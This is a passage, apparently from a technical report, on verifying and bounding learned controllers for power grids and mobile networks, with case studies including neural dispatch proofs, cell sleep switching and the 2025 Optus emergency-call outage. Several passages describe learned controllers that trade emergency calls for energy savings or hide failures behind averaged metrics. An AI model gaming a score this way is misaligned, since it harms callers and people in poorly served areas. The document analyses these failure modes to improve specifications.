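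Researchers test these networks on standard model grids and measure size in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

### What 100,000 test cases missed

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated the worst violation that such a network could cause. They used the linear approximation of power flow and seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 random cases and trained five networks, each with three layers of 50 neurons. A mixed-integer solver then found the exact worst case for each network, which took about five minutes on a laptop.

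On the 118-bus grid, which has a maximum demand of 4,242 MW, the largest breach of a generator limit averaged 8 MW per test case and reached 149 MW in the worst of the 100,000 cases. The true worst case was 998 MW, nearly a quarter of maximum demand. For power lines, the largest overload in the data was 16 MW, but the solver found one of 511 MW. The 57-bus grid was the only one with a proof that no demand in the permitted range could overload a line.

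Random sampling misses these cases because they lie at the edges of the permitted range. With 99 loads, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations in which every load is at its minimum or maximum. Errors also accumulate at a single generator, the "slack", which has to make up any difference between predicted generation and demand. About half of the 35 networks had their worst generator violation there.

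Some of these combinations may never happen, for example if two neighbouring towns always have similar demand. An operator can exclude them by setting linear limits on combinations of loads, but the proof then depends on those limits. Venzke and colleagues also found that a network performs much better when it is used on a narrower range of demand than it was trained on. On three grids, cutting eight percentage points from each end of the range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. An operator could therefore train a network on a wide range, use it only in the middle of that range, and monitor whether demand stays there.

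Later work tried to reduce the worst case during training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) added a penalty for breaking generator limits, which cut the worst generator violation by at least 25%. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) found the exact worst case for a grid with 1,354 buses, larger than any before. For a grid with 2,869 buses, it found only a loose bound.

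All of these results rest on the linear approximation, so they don't rule out low voltage on the grid itself.

### Full AC power flow

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) extended verification to the full AC power flow equations. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) then bounded the violation of every operating limit in their model on grids of 57 to 793 buses.

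Two neural network designs have been compared. In the first, the network predicts the generators' settings, and an ordinary power flow solver calculates the resulting voltages and line flows. The solver works by repeated approximation, which verification tools can't easily handle, so only the limits on the generators themselves could be verified. In the second, the network predicts the voltage at every bus. Line flows and generator outputs can be calculated directly from those voltages, so the verifier α,β-CROWN can bound them all.

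Giraud and colleagues trained each design with and without a penalty on its worst case. During training, a fast version of linear bound propagation estimated the worst violation over the whole range of demand, and the network learned to reduce it. The table gives the proven upper bounds for the voltage-predicting design. The figures are in "per unit", which means multiples of a reference value (for voltage, the nominal voltage).

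| Grid | Generator power, before → after | Voltage, before → after | Line flow, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

Part of these apparently enormous improvements comes from the verifier, which had 100 seconds for each search on the two smaller grids and 300 on the larger ones, and often ran out of time. The largest "before" figures for generators are mostly very loose bounds. On 5,000 test cases for the 793-bus grid, the worst generator violation was 0.75 before the special training and 0.76 after it. The training certainly made the network easier to bound, but it is unclear how much safer the network became, because the true worst case before training could lie anywhere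 between 0.75 and 3,820.

The bounds after training are still too high for a control room. A voltage violation of 0.35 on a 400 kV network would be 140 kV beyond the limit, while the British code normally permits a total range of only 60 kV. Giraud and colleagues accept that this bound may have to fall further. They are less worried about generators, because an operator can hold each one within its limits. However, another source then has to supply the missing power.

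The zero for lines on the 57-bus grid is the cleanest result, but the proof covers the lines only in the state that the network predicts. The predicted voltages imply a certain demand at each bus, which may differ from the actual demand. On the 57-bus grid, the average mismatch at individual loads was 1.6% for real power and 3.5% for reactive power. On the 793-bus grid, the mismatches were 15% and 28%, and the special training had increased them. The real grid would settle into a somewhat different state from the predicted one, and the proof doesn't bound the difference.

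Smaller networks would be easier to verify. In *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) started with a very small network and added ten neurons at a time to each hidden layer until the predictions stopped improving. For the 118-bus grid, two layers of 50 neurons were enough. This network had about a fifteenth as many parameters as the networks they compared it with, and the cost of its dispatch was closer to the optimum. They present this as a step towards verification but did not verify any networks. They also clipped each output to its permitted range, which removed every breach of those limits, but supply and demand at the buses still didn't quite match.

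*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a more thorough correction, in which a final "repair" layer turns the neural network's prediction into a solution that meets all the constraints of the optimisation problem. As with the exact filters described earlier, the guarantee does not depend on the size of the neural network. The safety of the solution does depend on how accurately the problem's equations describe the grid.

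### Controllers that are stable by construction

Dispatch sets a target for the next few minutes or hours, and faster controllers have to keep the grid steady in between. Researchers have proved stability for some of these faster controllers, whatever weights training produces.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) studies batteries and solar inverters that react to changes in frequency. Each controller measures the frequency at its own bus and adjusts its power without communicating with the others. A neural network can learn a response curve that costs less or limits frequency deviation better than a droop controller's straight line, but a badly shaped curve can make the grid unstable.

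A grid with a single machine shows which curves are safe. Let ω be the deviation from normal frequency, M the machine's inertia, D its natural damping and u(ω) the power that the controller takes out of the grid. If supply and demand otherwise balance, then

M × (rate of change of ω) = −Dω − u(ω)

The energy in the deviation, ½Mω², therefore changes at the rate −Dω² − ω·u(ω). If u always has the same sign as ω, neither term can be positive, so the energy is a Lyapunov function and falls until the deviation is gone.

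For a whole grid, Cui and colleagues add terms for the angles between the voltages at neighbouring buses, which determine how much power flows between them. They prove that the grid returns to a steady state if every controller's output is zero when the deviation is zero and always rises with the deviation. They then build the neural network so that it can only produce curves of this kind, and train it to find the best one. The proof holds for any curve the network can produce. It doesn't depend on the grid's layout or on the exact inertia of its machines, so it still holds under many of the modelling errors that would invalidate a dispatch proof.

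It does depend on other simplifications:

- Every voltage stays at its nominal value, and reactive power plays no part.
- The lines lose no energy.
- Generators follow a simple two-variable model.
- Controllers react without delay.
- The grid starts with angles of less than 90 degrees between connected buses, and a steady state exists for it to reach.

The proof can fail if a controller acts on an old measurement, because the frequency may already have swung to the other side of its nominal value. Then u and ω have opposite signs, and the controller adds energy to the swing. Cui and colleagues ran their simulations with a more detailed generator model and with the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency. Their controllers stayed stable, but some that had learned without the constraint did not. The theorem doesn't cover the detailed model, however. It also assumes fixed voltages,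 so it doesn't apply to the Iberian blackout or the unstable turbine controllers at Hornsea.

Even where the theorem applies, a stable grid may settle outside its frequency limits. Suppose all the equipment that responds to frequency together adds 2,000 MW for each hertz the frequency falls. After a loss of 1,800 MW, a grid running at 50 Hz settles at 49.1 Hz. It is stable, but the British standard requires at least 49.5 Hz. The theorem also doesn't establish how low the frequency may dip before it settles.

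Yuanyuan Shi, Guannan Qu and colleagues applied the same principle to voltage on local networks in 2022, and *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) has the same aim. Each controller measures the voltage where it is connected and adjusts reactive power to correct it. Here the adjustment must have the right strength as well as the right direction, because controllers act in steps and can overshoot.

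How strongly a controller should correct a voltage error depends on the reactance of the wires. Suppose a controller's model predicts that each correction will shift the voltage by 1.5 times the error. If the model is right, the error changes sign and halves at each step, so it dies away. If the reactance is actually 50% higher than the model assumes, each correction shifts the voltage by 2.25 times the error, which then changes sign and grows by a quarter at each step. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses the case where the layout of a local network also changes, as it does whenever someone opens or closes a switch.

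### Fewer violations, but no bound

Much of the research on "safe" reinforcement learning for grids proves weaker guarantees than the name suggests. A common approach caps the controller's average violation and raises the penalty during training whenever the controller exceeds the cap. A controller allowed an average overshoot of 0.1% a day could meet that cap by staying within limits for 99 days and overshooting by 10% on the hundredth.

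*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) combines such a penalty with correction. Before each action during training, a simulator predicts the resulting voltages. If any would be out of range, a "human-guidance" module, which is a program that imitates an operator, tries switching a capacitor bank, then adjusting a battery's reactive power, and finally adjusting its real power. On a simulated feeder (a local distribution line) with 13 nodes, the method produced less severe voltage violations and lower losses than the alternatives. This shows that the correction helps, but not how severe the remaining violations could be.

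In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied emergencies in which an operator restores voltage by disconnecting customers. They tried a constrained method and a barrier-function method to avoid disconnecting more customers than necessary. Their evidence also comes from simulations, using a 39-bus grid.

Projection gives a firmer result if the permitted set is exact. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) applies it to batteries and buildings whose owners have no map of the local network. A model trained on past data predicts every voltage, and the method changes the planned actions as little as possible to keep the predicted voltages within limits. The real voltages stay within limits only if the predictions are right. If someone could prove that the predictions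 were never wrong by more than 1%, keeping the predicted voltages 1% inside each limit would guarantee that the real ones stayed within limits. The published method has no such margin.

In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) control electronic devices that move power between feeders and between the three phases of the supply, on a simulated feeder with 123 buses. An exact projection keeps each device within its own physical limits, but keeping the network within its voltage limits depends on a learned classifier. The classifier predicts whether the devices' combined actions are safe and triggers a second controller if it predicts they aren't. Hussain and colleagues derive probabilistic bounds for the framework, which they call "soft" guarantees.

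Even a perfect test record would not guarantee that a learned controller stays within the grid's limits. If a controller passes 5,000 independent test cases without a violation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its violation rate is below 0.06%. A controller that acts every 15 minutes could therefore still break a limit about 21 times a year, even if the coming year resembles the tests.

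### Switching lines and substations

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's layout, which costs almost nothing, but the number of possible layouts is vast. The French transmission operator, RTE, has run competitions on this problem since 2019, called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors' programs manage a grid in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator, and score by keeping it running at low cost through changing demand and, in some rounds, deliberate attacks on its lines. A team from Baidu won both tracks of the main 2020 competition. Leading entries often use a neural network to shortlist actions, then simulate those actions before choosing one. This is a sensible precaution, but looking only a short way ahead has the same weakness as the one-step shield described earlier.

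The organisers have since paid more attention to the role of human operators. In a 2021 round of the competition, programs also had to warn an operator in time when they predicted that they would fail. AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, studies arrangements ranging from assistants that only give advice to autonomous systems that humans supervise. Competition scores record only how programs performed in simulated scenarios, so they place no bound on what could happen in other scenarios.

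*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that decides which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. On a 118-bus grid, a conventional solver needs more than 15 hours to make this decision, and an operator has less than a day. To search systematically for harmful scenarios, the researchers model an attacker who chooses the demand and fire risk to make the network's decisions as harmful as possible, and a defender who then adjusts the power stations to keep as many customers connected as possible.

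The search took about 30 seconds for the largest network, which had nearly ten million parameters. On a 24-bus grid, it found cases that cut off roughly three times as much demand as the worst of 100 random samples. On the 118-bus grid, the cases it found cut off 22 to 44% more. Each result is only a lower bound on the worst case, so the method can expose dangerous cases but can't certify safety. It also doesn't separate the network's mistakes from justified cuts, because the attacker can raise the priority given to preventing fires, and an ideal controller might then switch off many of the same lines.

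### The distance to a national control room

The largest grid with verified bounds under full AC power flow has 793 buses, and those bounds are still too loose to use. The largest grid with an exact worst case has 1,354 buses, but that result relies on a linear approximation of power flow. By comparison, the research snapshots RTE has released of the French transmission grid contain about 6,500 buses.

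Venzke and colleagues verify a grid with every line in service, as do Giraud and colleagues, so their proofs don't address the N-1 rule. The proofs also don't cover how quickly power stations can change their output between one dispatch and the next, which Giraud and colleagues leave for future work.

Machine learning mostly supplies forecasts in live control rooms. For example, Great Britain's operator, NESO, uses solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. People and conventional software still make the decisions, and reserves cover forecast errors. No transmission operator is publicly known to run a learned controller with a formal guarantee. In June 2026, Khandelwal and colleagues still described verification as a primary barrier to deployment.

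An operator who wanted to use a fast dispatch network today could avoid much of the difficulty by checking each answer instead of the network. In the first of Giraud and colleagues' two designs, an ordinary solver calculates the full state of the grid after every prediction, and the design is still 40 to 140 times faster than conventional optimisation. Software could compare the calculated state with every limit, simulate the loss of each major component, and return to the conventional method whenever a check failed. Each dispatch that passed would meet the written limits, as far as the grid model is accurate. Passing would not guarantee that later predictions would also pass, and the conventional method would have to be fast enough to serve as the backup.

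## Writing down what acceptable mobile and data service means

Software can check a decision about a power grid against limits that engineers have already written as inequalities. A mobile operator's obligations come from laws, contracts and its own plans, and most are too loosely worded for software to check. The table shows one way to write them precisely, using illustrative figures that don't come from any real operator.

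| Obligation | What a specification could require | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Any phone with a signal from any network reaches the emergency operator within 20 seconds | Hard requirement |
| Coverage | The signal exceeds a set strength at every point on the coverage map | Hard where a licence demands it |
| Priority traffic | An ambulance crew's data arrives within 100 milliseconds even when the cell is full | Contractual target |
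| Availability | Each cell works for at least 99.9% of the year | Contractual target |
| Delay | 99% of data packets arrive within 50 milliseconds | Contractual target |
| Dropped connections | Fewer than 0.5% of calls end before somebody hangs up | Contractual target or preference |
| Throughput | At least 95% of phones get 10 megabits per second (Mbps) or more | Contractual for some businesses, otherwise a preference |
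| Energy use | As low as the other rows allow | Preference |

A hard requirement rules out an action no matter how much money the action would save. A contractual target allows a stated amount of failure and often sets a penalty for exceeding that amount. A preference is something the operator may trade away.

Reinforcement learning often combines hard requirements, contractual targets and energy use in a single score, so a large enough energy saving can outweigh any failure. If each kilowatt-hour saved earns one point and each failed emergency call loses 10,000, the controller scores higher by saving 10,001 kilowatt-hours and letting one call fail. To prevent this, the controller should first discard every action that breaks a hard requirement, then every action that would miss a contractual target too often, and choose the remaining action that uses the least energy.

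Emergency calls are the clearest hard requirement. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, expects operators to carry them to the emergency service "at all times". Many other requirements are less strict. In its *Inquiry into Triple Zero Service Outages* (2025), the consumer body ACCAN complains that Australia doesn't regulate mobile infrastructure as an essential service.

A radio network cannot carry a call from a place with no signal, so the requirement can only apply where there is one. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) makes this distinction and treats coverage gaps as a matter of geography and investment. Even with a signal, an occasional call will fail because of interference. A specification can therefore set an absolute rule that the controller must never remove a caller's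 last working route, and a separate bound on the probability that a call fails for other reasons.

### How averages hide failures

Suppose an operator with 10,000 cells promises that 99.99% of cell-hours will meet its service target. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the network has 87.6 million cell-hours, so 8,760 of them can miss the target. That allows either about 53 minutes of failure at every cell or a full year of failure at the only cell serving a village.

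An energy-saving controller may concentrate failures in this way, because putting equipment to sleep appears to disrupt service least where few people use the network. Weighting each hour by traffic would make the problem worse, since the village would hardly count.

A limit for each cell protects the village better. If every cell has to meet the target in 99.9% of hours, none can fail for more than about nine hours a year. Those nine hours could still come in one night, or several neighbouring cells could fail together, so the specification also needs to limit how long an interruption can last and how many neighbouring cells can fail at once.

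Averaging over phones or over time can hide poor service in a similar way. Nine phones at 22 Mbps and one at 2 Mbps average 20 Mbps. A cell that delivers 20 Mbps for 13 minutes and no data for 2 minutes averages about 17 Mbps over the quarter-hour, so it meets a 15 Mbps target even though every video call on it froze.

### Who may lose service when a cell sleeps

A controller that puts cells to sleep when it predicts low demand will sometimes be wrong. The specification has to state who may lose what, for how long and with what probability. For example:

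- No phone may lose its only usable route for calls. A cell that carries little data may still be the only one on which an older phone can make a voice call.
- A phone may drop below 10 Mbps because a cell is asleep, but for no more than five minutes at a time.
- For each cell, the chance of a longer shortfall in any month must be at most 1%.

In a network of 10,000 cells, the last condition still allows an average of 100 cells a month to have a long shortfall. How early the controller must wake a cell then depends on how long the cell takes to wake up, as in the earlier base-station example.

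One published controller accepts at least part of such a specification. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicts from the past two and a half hours of load whether a 5G cell can switch off for the next 15 minutes while 4G cells at the same site carry its traffic. The study used a month of data from a European operator, covering 70 5G cells at 24 urban sites.

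The operator sets a minimum throughput between 0 and 25 Mbps and an outage tolerance of 10, 5 or 3%. The neural network estimates the probability that the 5G cell is needed, and the cell sleeps only if that probability is below a threshold. For 10 Mbps and a 5% tolerance, the threshold is about 0.2. When the operator changes the requirement, only the threshold changes, so the neural network does not need retraining.

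With perfect knowledge, a controller could have kept the cells off for 78.6% of the time at the 0 Mbps setting and 27.3% at 25 Mbps. The neural network achieved between 63% and 96% of the possible savings in a week of data it hadn't seen. It slightly exceeded the outage tolerance in several cases. The thresholds came from the previous week's data, and Reiss and colleagues attribute the excess outages to changing patterns of use. They expect the model's fit to worsen over months and years as 5G traffic grows.

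The outage tolerance is a share of only the quarter-hours in which the cell was needed. At 10 Mbps, the cell is needed 32.2% of the time, so a 5% tolerance allows about 2.7 hours of inadequate service per cell per week. At 25 Mbps, the cell is needed 72.7% of the time, so a 3% tolerance allows more, about 3.7 hours. All 70 cells share one threshold, so most of the inadequate service could fall on a few of them.

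Live networks provide much better evidence about energy savings than about service. GSMA reports that AI power management often saves 10 to 20% of radio network power in live deployments, and that trials tend to show higher savings. The operator Sunrise cut its network energy use by about 10% after introducing AI. But simple timers and manual shutdowns typically save 5 to 10%, so some of these savings may have been possible without AI.

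GSMA lists these savings but not their effects on users. GSMA's *Bharti Airtel*, a case study of an Indian operator's plan for about 200,000 sites, mentions "maintaining user experience" but gives no figures for slower data or dropped calls. Its 8 to 10% annual energy saving is a potential future saving, not a measured result.

Researchers sometimes report both energy efficiency and service quality. Reiss and colleagues cite a study, based on open data from Telecom Italia, in which a controller improved energy efficiency by 10.4% and preserved service quality for 99.6% of users. To check these results against a specification, an operator would still need to know whether the other 0.4% were the same people every day.

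### What makes demand and phones hard to model

In a power grid, the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out, so engineers can often work out a missing measurement from the others. No such law connects demand in one mobile cell to demand in the next, because demand depends on what people want to do with their phones. A concert or a cancelled train can change it within minutes.

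Recorded traffic also understates demand when service is poor, because people give up. If a controller leaves an area short of capacity, the controller's own data may show no unmet demand there.

The kind of traffic is changing too. According to GSMA, phones normally send about 10% of mobile traffic and receive the rest, but they send about 25% of the traffic from generative AI applications. GSMA estimates that AI-related traffic could make up 15 to 60% of mobile data by 2030, and warns that automated agents may produce intense bursts that are hard to plan for. Guarantees based on probabilities estimated from past traffic may therefore be unreliable.

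The proof in the base-station example avoids this problem because it relies on an assumed limit on how fast load can rise, not on a forecast. The operator still has to set that limit high enough to cover sudden surges, but not so high that every cell must stay active all night.

Operators can see only part of the radio conditions on their networks. For example, a phone that has lost its signal in a basement can't report it. Reiss and colleagues had figures for each cell every 15 minutes, but no record of what would have happened with a 5G cell switched off. They estimated this by calculating how busy the 4G cells would be if they took on its load, then predicting the average speed per phone from that. Their "outages" are therefore errors estimated with a model, and a real phone at the edge of a 4G cell might have had a much lower speed than the average.

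Phones are another source of error. Some models relied on 3G to make emergency calls, and operators blocked about 276,000 phones when Australia's last 3G networks closed in October 2024, according to the Department of Infrastructure. In September 2025, an emergency call from a Samsung phone with out-of-date software failed in New South Wales, although no network outage was detected. The investigation revealed that some older Samsung models might not reach the emergency service when only Vodafone's network was available. An update could not fix about 49,000 of these phones.

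Even a perfect model of every mast and antenna would have wrongly predicted that the call from New South Wales would connect. The cautious assumption is that a phone won't switch to another operator's network. A controller verified under that assumption could never put its operator's last active cell covering an area to sleep because another operator's signal was available there.

### Optus, 18 September 2025

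The emergency-call failure at the Australian operator Optus began with a routine firewall upgrade, not with an AI. The failure is a good test for a specification because almost everything except emergency calls kept working.

Shortly after midnight, engineers at Nokia, Optus's contractor, locked a gateway in South Australia without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly, then registered again through other gateways. Calls to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number, were affected differently because each one needed a new registration.

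Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published an account of the review that reports 605 emergency call attempts. Of these, 150 connected, 84 by another route within Optus and 66 through a rival's network. The other 455 (75%) never got through. The failure lasted about 14 hours, and iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation* (2026) links it to two deaths. ACMA (2026), which has taken Optus to court, counts 1,005 alleged breaches of each of two duties. Its figure may be higher because some people called more than once.

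Figures for coverage, data speed and ordinary calls would have given little sign of the fault. Optus monitored emergency calls, but only as a national total. Telstra, the rival operator that answers all Triple Zero calls, noticed nothing unusual either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra answers about 32,000 of these calls a day, or roughly 18,700 in an average 14 hours. The 455 missing calls were about 2.4% of that, too few for Telstra to distinguish from normal variation.

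There were more specific warnings. An alert appeared within minutes, but Nokia's engineers attributed it to the planned work. Another followed about half an hour later. Checks after the change showed that the rate of failed calls was rising, but the engineers missed this. From 10:13, five customers told Optus that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff escalated none of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 13:31. Service returned about an hour later.

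A separate monitor for each region could have raised the alarm after very few calls. Suppose 2% of emergency calls normally fail, and the monitor bets, as described earlier, that 75% now do. Each failure multiplies its imaginary money by 0.75/0.02, or 37.5, and each success by 0.25/0.98, or about a quarter. Two failures in a row turn £1 into £1,406, above the £1,000 needed for an alarm. Optus customers in the affected area attempted an average of 43 emergency calls an hour, so the alarm should have come quickly even on a quiet night.

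This works only if the network records failed attempts promptly, and Optus struggled to count them. On the day, it told Telstra that only about ten calls appeared to be affected. After an earlier Optus outage in 2023, the count of failed emergency calls rose from an initial 228 to about 2,700 (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*).

A Telstra outage in July 2026 affected a similar number of emergency calls, with 604 meeting an error, but was far easier to see. At its peak it disrupted about 45% of calls and data, which any dashboard of ordinary performance would have shown. These figures come from Telstra's evidence to a Senate inquiry, as relayed in *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from The Nationals, a political party.

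Optus already had a legal duty to carry emergency calls, but it had no version of that duty specific enough for engineers or software to check before changing a piece of equipment. For example, a rule could forbid taking a gateway out of service until test calls show that emergency calls from every region it serves connect by another route.

Checking that staff followed the procedure would not have been enough. Schott's review lists ten mistakes and blames a lack of discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by an engineer who studies incidents, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway correctly carried out the procedure that colleagues had selected and three reviewers had approved. It was the wrong procedure. An Optus engineer had asked for the isolation as a precaution, although the six previous upgrades of this type had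 not used it.

Even a verifier with the right property might have approved the change if its world model treated emergency calls like ordinary ones and predicted that they would register again through another gateway. The model also needed to include the timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Optus had cut this from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google phones could not retry after a failed call. Other Australian operators use 150 to 600 seconds. The shorter setting appears to have made phones less likely to reach another network, so this repair probably worsened another fault.

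In laboratory tests, Apple phones that received no response within 10 to 12 seconds began searching for 3G, which no longer existed. Some reached another operator after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones often tried several routes at once, but successful calls still frequently took 40 to 60 seconds.

The specification therefore also needs a time limit. Without one, a call that connects after a minute of silence would count as a success. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that Schott doubts people in an emergency would wait that long. In August 2026, the government and operators planned a campaign to tell callers to stay on the line for up to 60 seconds. If a guarantee relies on callers following this advice, its world model has to include how long frightened people will wait in silence.

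The Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* describes a planned code that would require operators to test devices and the whole emergency-call route every six months. These tests could find a bad combination of phone and timer, but they would not reveal a gateway that someone locked after the latest test.

Falling back to another network also requires that network to have spare capacity. Telstra has warned that its network could be overloaded if Optus or Vodafone customers moved to it during an outage, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands*. An energy-saving controller that plans only for its own operator's customers could make this worse by putting to sleep cells that a rival's customers would suddenly need.

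## Guarantees for telecommunications controllers, alone and together

Network engineers already routinely prove where packets, the small addressed chunks of data that networks carry, can and can't go. Routers forward packets using rules based on the address. Software can check those rules for reachability (traffic for a destination always has a route there) and isolation (traffic from one place can never get to another). Large cloud companies have run such checks for years.

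Suppose addresses run from 0 to 255. The router at a base station sends packets for 0–99 to router A and packets for 100–199 to router B, and drops the rest. Router A delivers 0–49 to the emergency-call gateway and 50–99 to the internet. Router B delivers 100–149 to the internet and 150–199 to the server that configures the base stations. These rules split the addresses into five groups. Every packet in a group takes the same path, so the software only has to follow one packet from each. It proves that all packets for the gateway have a route. It also finds that a phone could send packets to the configuration server. An engineer can close this security hole with one more rule at router B.

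Rules can match on about 100 bits of a real packet, which allows more than 10³⁰ combinations, but the rules usually divide these into a manageable number of groups. Some tools work out the forwarding rules from configuration files and check them before anyone installs the files. They can repeat the check with each link removed in turn, much like the N-1 rule for grids. The proof doesn't depend on who wrote the configuration, so an operator could let an AI propose changes and install only those that pass.

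These tools model routes but not the amount of traffic. If the rules send 14 gigabits per second over a link that can carry 10, every packet has a valid route and the configuration passes, though more than a quarter of the traffic can't get through. The tools also treat each link as fixed, but a phone's radio link can disappear when its owner walks into a basement. Completing a call also takes more than a valid route, as the Optus failure showed.

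### Proofs about one learned controller

Learned controllers mostly deal with the load and radio conditions that forwarding checks leave out. The best-studied example is congestion control, in which each sender on a shared network decides how fast to transmit. Sending too fast makes packets queue up and get lost, while sending too slowly wastes capacity.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduces a tool called whiRL and uses it to check ten properties of three learned controllers. One of them, the congestion controller Aurora, receives three measurements of delay and loss from each of the last ten steps, or 30 numbers in total. To check several decisions in a row, whiRL chains together one copy of the neural network per step and passes the chain to the verifier Marabou. After each step, new measurements replace the oldest ones and may take any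 value the property allows, so the check covers anything the internet might do within those limits. Each extra step makes the problem harder by adding another copy of Aurora's 48 neurons, so checking ten steps means verifying a network of 480 neurons.

| Controller | What it decides | Neurons | Properties violated | Properties with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | How fast to send data | 48 | 2 of 4 | 2, checked for up to 8 and 10 steps |
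| Pensieve | The quality of streamed video | 384 | 1 of 2 | 1, checked for up to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | Which computing job to start next | 20 | 3 of 4 | 1, proved |

Some of the violations were serious. In one run, Aurora kept cutting its rate under excellent conditions until it reached the minimum and stayed there. Pensieve could stream a whole short video at the lowest quality even though every download was fast. Eliyahu and colleagues warn against reading too much into these failures, because they had to retrain Aurora with a type of neuron that Marabou could handle, and because some of the original systems include hand-written rules that override bad decisions.

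The checks that found no violations in Aurora and Pensieve covered only short runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this limit with k-induction. Their tool searches for k bad steps in a row, starting from any state. If none exist, no run of any length can contain k bad steps in a row. For Aurora under excellent conditions, a bad step is one where the rate doesn't rise, and the tool ruled out two in a row within seconds. Under heavy packet loss, where the rate should fall, it took about four and a half hours to rule out five bad steps in a row.

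The proof for excellent conditions contradicts the earlier finding that Aurora could cut its rate to the minimum and stay there. Amir and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two studies may have used differently trained copies of Aurora. In that case both results could be right, since a proof about a neural network covers only one set of weights.

Amir and colleagues proved that DeepRM's violations were the norm. When the queue holds identical jobs, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if the computers have no room for it. A test might have found one such mistake, but the proof showed that the controller had never learned to wait.

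Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same score and found that the copies responded differently from one another to conditions outside the training data. This matters because Aurora was trained with only one sender, one receiver and one link (*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, 2024).

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) checks broader properties than earlier work by comparing two copies of the same controller, one with input x and the other with a slightly different input x + s. A robustness property requires the two outputs to differ by at most d for every x in the operating range and every small s. A monotonicity property requires, for example, that a sender never speeds up by more than d when packet loss rises. These properties can be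 written without knowing the right action for any particular input, which helps because reinforcement learning is useful mainly where the right action is unknown. The paper's tool, diffRL, splits each property into smaller ones that existing verifiers can check. On Aurora, Pensieve and a controller that allocates wireless capacity, diffRL found violations that checks around single points could miss, but some properties were still too hard for the verifiers.

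### Training towards a proof

Engineers can't tell from a failed proof how to repair the controller. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024; called Canopy in its 2026 version) therefore puts the verifier inside the training loop. It starts from Orca, a neural network with two layers of 256 neurons that adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. At each training step, interval propagation bounds the network's possible outputs, and the reward rises with the share of that range within the permitted limits.

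The main property requires that the window not grow after several steps of long delays and not shrink after several steps of short ones. On recorded and artificial network conditions, the verifier could prove the long-delay part at 50 to 66% of time steps and the short-delay part at 62 to 71%. For the original Orca, it could prove them at between a sixth and a half as many steps. The new controller also cut the longest delays by up to 78% compared with Orca, with similar use of the link.

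The training made good behaviour more common and easier to prove, but it didn't produce a controller that is safe on all inputs. The verifier could not complete the proof at a third or more of the steps. Each certificate covers a range of delays but fixes the other measurements at their values at that moment, so the operator can't obtain it before deployment.

A sender could easily satisfy the property at every step by keeping its old window whenever the proof fails, because an unchanged window neither grows nor shrinks. This wouldn't guarantee good service, since the old window may be far too large or too small. None of these proofs shows that a shared link stays uncongested, because that also depends on the other senders.

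### A filter for queues

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, prove something about the network as well. They place a filter between any controller, learned or not, and the equipment that forwards packets. Let q be the data waiting in a queue, A the most that can arrive before the next decision, and Q the queue's limit. To stay within the limit, the amount s that leaves the queue must satisfy

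s ≥ q + A − Q

If 60 megabytes are waiting, up to 50 more may arrive and the limit is 100, at least 10 must leave. If the controller proposes sending less, the filter raises the amount. When no action can satisfy every limit, the filter reports this and chooses the action that breaks the limits least.

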